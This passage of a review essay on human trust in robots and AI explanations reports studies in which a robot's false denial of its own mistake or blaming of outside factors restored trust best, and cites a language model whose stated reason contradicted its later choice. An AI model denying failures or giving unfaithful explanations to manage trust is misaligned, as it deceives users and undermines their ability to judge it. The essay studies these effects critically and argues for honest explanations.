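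Given the scoring, trust in the robot may not have been worth restoring. A successful robot delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering by hand earned 30. At a 75% success rate, letting the robot go alone earned 12.5 points on average (0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100), less than half as much as steering. The robot would have needed a success rate of about 87% to be the better choice. Steering took more effort, but participants were told to maximise their score, and a message that restored their trust would on average have lowered that score.

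*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reviews research which found that explanations, apologies and promises all restore less trust as failures accumulate, and that a broken promise does more damage than a simpler response. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites earlier evidence that detailed, specific explanations of a failure work better than generic ones. This is consistent with the hospital results, but a specific explanation is useful only if the robot has correctly identified what went wrong.

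### When the robot contradicts a person's memory

Players in the firefighting game doubted a robot that had a good reason, but people can also follow a robot when they have grounds for doubt. Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, showed 176 people videos in which a home healthcare robot tells a fictional user to take their medicine at 4 pm, but the user remembers 5 pm. With low transparency, the robot only states the time, while with high transparency it gives a detailed explanation with system records, including that someone changed the schedule on an iPad through the family's shared account.

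When asked to put themselves in the user's place, 113 people chose the robot's time and 53 chose the remembered time. Of these people, 73% chose the robot's time when transparency was low and 63% when it was high, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The explanation changed what people thought had happened. With low transparency, half thought the most likely reason was a mistake by the user, such as misremembering the time. With high transparency, only 22% thought so, while 35% thought someone else had changed the robot's information. Most still followed the robot, even though an unexplained change to a medicine schedule is a good reason to ask the family or a doctor first.

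Wang and colleagues describe this as a tendency towards overtrust. But the scenario doesn't establish which time was right, so it's unclear how many participants chose wrongly. Participants were also judging someone else's memory, and an hour's difference may have seemed harmless. People might defend their own memory more firmly, especially if they were about to take the tablet.

### Predicting what a system will do

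If an explanation gives people a better mental model of a system, they should be able to predict its behaviour in a slightly different situation. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested this with the language model GPT-4, which participants knew only as a "robot". Each of the 28 participants read a yes/no question and the robot's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question. They predicted first without seeing the robot's explanation of its original answer, then after seeing it.

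| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.21 | 4.38 |

People became much more confident after reading explanations but made only about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Hong and Roth present this as evidence that explanations help users understand a model, but it gives more reason for concern, because confidence rose much more than accuracy. In their examples, an explanation helped when it stated a rule that also applied to the second question. Another misled a participant by comparing postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs. The participant concluded that the robot would call police work dangerous and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

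The same kind of explanation helped language models much more than it helped people. When Hong and Roth asked two models to make the predictions, explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger model's by about 15. Researchers who use a language model in place of human participants could therefore greatly overestimate how much an explanation helps people.

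This also limits what a larger and more favourable study can tell us about people. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested the explanations of 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two respects. Other language models predicted the answers. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement each model's explanations delivered:

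gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation scores 1 if it allows perfect prediction and 0 if it is useless. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. The same formula gives about 0.05 for Hong and Roth's human participants, although the questions and models were different.

Mayne and colleagues treat this gain as a measure of faithfulness. To check whether the models had special knowledge of themselves, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points. A model's own explanation therefore contains some extra information about its decisions, but about nine-tenths of the benefit came from information that another model could also supply, which makes prediction a rather weak test of faithfulness. An outside explanation would probably help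 much less with a system that doesn't reason like the model explaining it, such as the Q-learning agent in Frogger.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight and gave the principle of not taking active measures as its reason. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

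These results apply only partly to robots. A yes/no answer is much easier to predict than a path, and people at a desk can reread an explanation. But someone working with a robot can watch what it does and correct a false impression, which Hong and Roth's participants could not do. Many robots also get their explanations from a separate program, which may have less information about the decision than a language model has about its own. The rise in confidence does seem to apply to robots, since Wortham found one among people who heard the robot R5 on video.

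### Explanations as a signal of competence

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, offer a reason for this confidence. Checking an explanation takes effort, so people often don't do it. Instead, they judge the system as a whole, and take the mere presence of an explanation as a "general signal of competence". If this is right, a fluent explanation will make people accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

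In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, an influential early experiment, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave people an AI assistant that was about as accurate as they were on tasks from three datasets. Working with the assistant improved people's results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations only made people more likely to accept the assistant's recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

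Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, repeated the test with explanations from a modern language model. They asked 308 people eight hard factual questions and showed them an AI answer to each, half of which were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The last column averages people's accuracy over right and wrong AI answers.

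| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | People's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as appropriate trust requires. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the reduction in agreement with wrong answers. People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

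The length of an explanation may not matter much. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants knew something relevant that the AI had not considered. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. If participants had been weighing the arguments, extensive reasoning would probably have affected their agreement more than brief reasoning did, or reminded them of what the AI had left out.

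But people do pay some attention to the content. In the study by Kim and colleagues, three of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One answer was that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but the explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. Participants agreed with these answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions arose by chance on particular questions, so the questions may account for some of the difference. Still, 19 participants wrote that contradictions had made them disagree with the AI.

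Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) also tested reasoning traces in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave difficult science and mathematics problems to people who had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve them. Five groups of 25 participants judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
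|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, reasoning traces raised people's acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. One-sided arguments did increase acceptance of wrong answers, but only by about four percentage points. The paper concludes that both persuade people regardless of whether the answer is correct, but its figures don't support this for traces. People rated the one-sided arguments highest for helping them understand how the AI had reached its answer, and the reasoning traces lowest, although another model had written the arguments afterwards.

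An explanation does signal competence, but that is only part of what it does. People can also use its content when they are able to spot a fault. A contradiction between two numbers is easy to see, but the study of simulated rescue agents suggests that a false statement about why a robot turned left usually isn't.

### Helping people catch errors

Designers can try to make people think before they accept an AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a picture of a meal and replace it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some versions showed its suggestion and explanation immediately, while others made people choose for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

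| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think reduced overtrust but did not eliminate it. When the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. The people who trusted and liked the system most also tended to do worst when it was wrong, so a designer who chose a version by its satisfaction ratings could easily pick the one with which people miss the most AI errors.

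Some of these measures suit robots better than others. An operator watching a vehicle spiral slowly to the surface could write down a likely cause before seeing the vehicle's explanation. Someone walking with a guide robot could not wait 30 seconds, because the robot would cover 45 metres in that time.

Stating uncertainty is quicker. In one version of the meal task, the AI added a confidence percentage to its explanation whenever it was unsure, but people did not do significantly better than with the explanation alone. Palod and colleagues cite an earlier study in which confidence scores made people's trust more appropriate but didn't improve their decisions, because people couldn't tell which answers with the same score were right. A robot's confidence figure would probably be more useful with a reason that someone can act on, such as "I'm unsure because my left camera is dirty."

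There is better evidence for giving users answers they can verify, as the results for sources show, but users have to make the effort to check them. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. People were right 60.1% of the time when they clicked and 49.2% when they didn't, though those who clicked may already have been more careful. The sources were also mostly accurate, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they don't support the answer well. For a robot, the equivalent of a source might be the camera image of a blocked hallway, shown beside the explanation so that users don't have to click.

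In the study by Palod and colleagues, people were least likely to accept wrong answers when given arguments for and against an answer. MIRIAM similarly lists several possible reasons, but it doesn't include evidence against them. All these remedies come from experiments with text or pictures, in which people had time to think and nothing was moving.

### Restoring trust without deceiving people

Researchers who study trust repair often compare messages by how much trust they restore. Designing robots to maximise that is risky, because a false message may work best. Webb and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a robot departed from a person's directions. The robot repaired trust most by blaming outside factors and least by admitting a failure of integrity. In the hospital study, denial preserved high trust better than any other message.

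Mangalindan and colleagues want to use their model to adjust people's trust in real time. A program that chose messages only by the model's probabilities would have the robot deny a mistake whenever trust was high, but the researchers say a robot should deny a mistake only if it didn't make one. That rule is necessary, but honest explanations can also create too much trust. A robot could truthfully explain each failure as an isolated fault, and the user might never notice how often such faults occur.

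*Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (Mazzola, Ali and colleagues, 2025) proposes justified trust as the goal. The robot's abilities must meet the person's expectations, and it must communicate enough for the person to understand its behaviour. The firefighting robot's explanation meets this standard because it was true, it corrected the player's mistaken impression that the robot was unwilling to help, and the robot then came back. The hospital robot's claim that a problem "won't happen again" does not meet it, because the next robot was just as likely to fail.

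There is a case for relying less on explanations. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that explanations should help people take effective action, but that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, go further and want experts to test and certify how well a system performs instead of relying on explanations after the fact. Such testing would help with the decision in the hospital, though it wouldn't tell an operator why a vehicle has just surfaced. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) similarly recommends showing people who trust a robot too much when it may fail, and showing those who trust it too little what it can do. The hospital robot could say, "About one in four of my deliveries fails." That would probably reduce people's trust, and they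 would score more points by steering the robot themselves.
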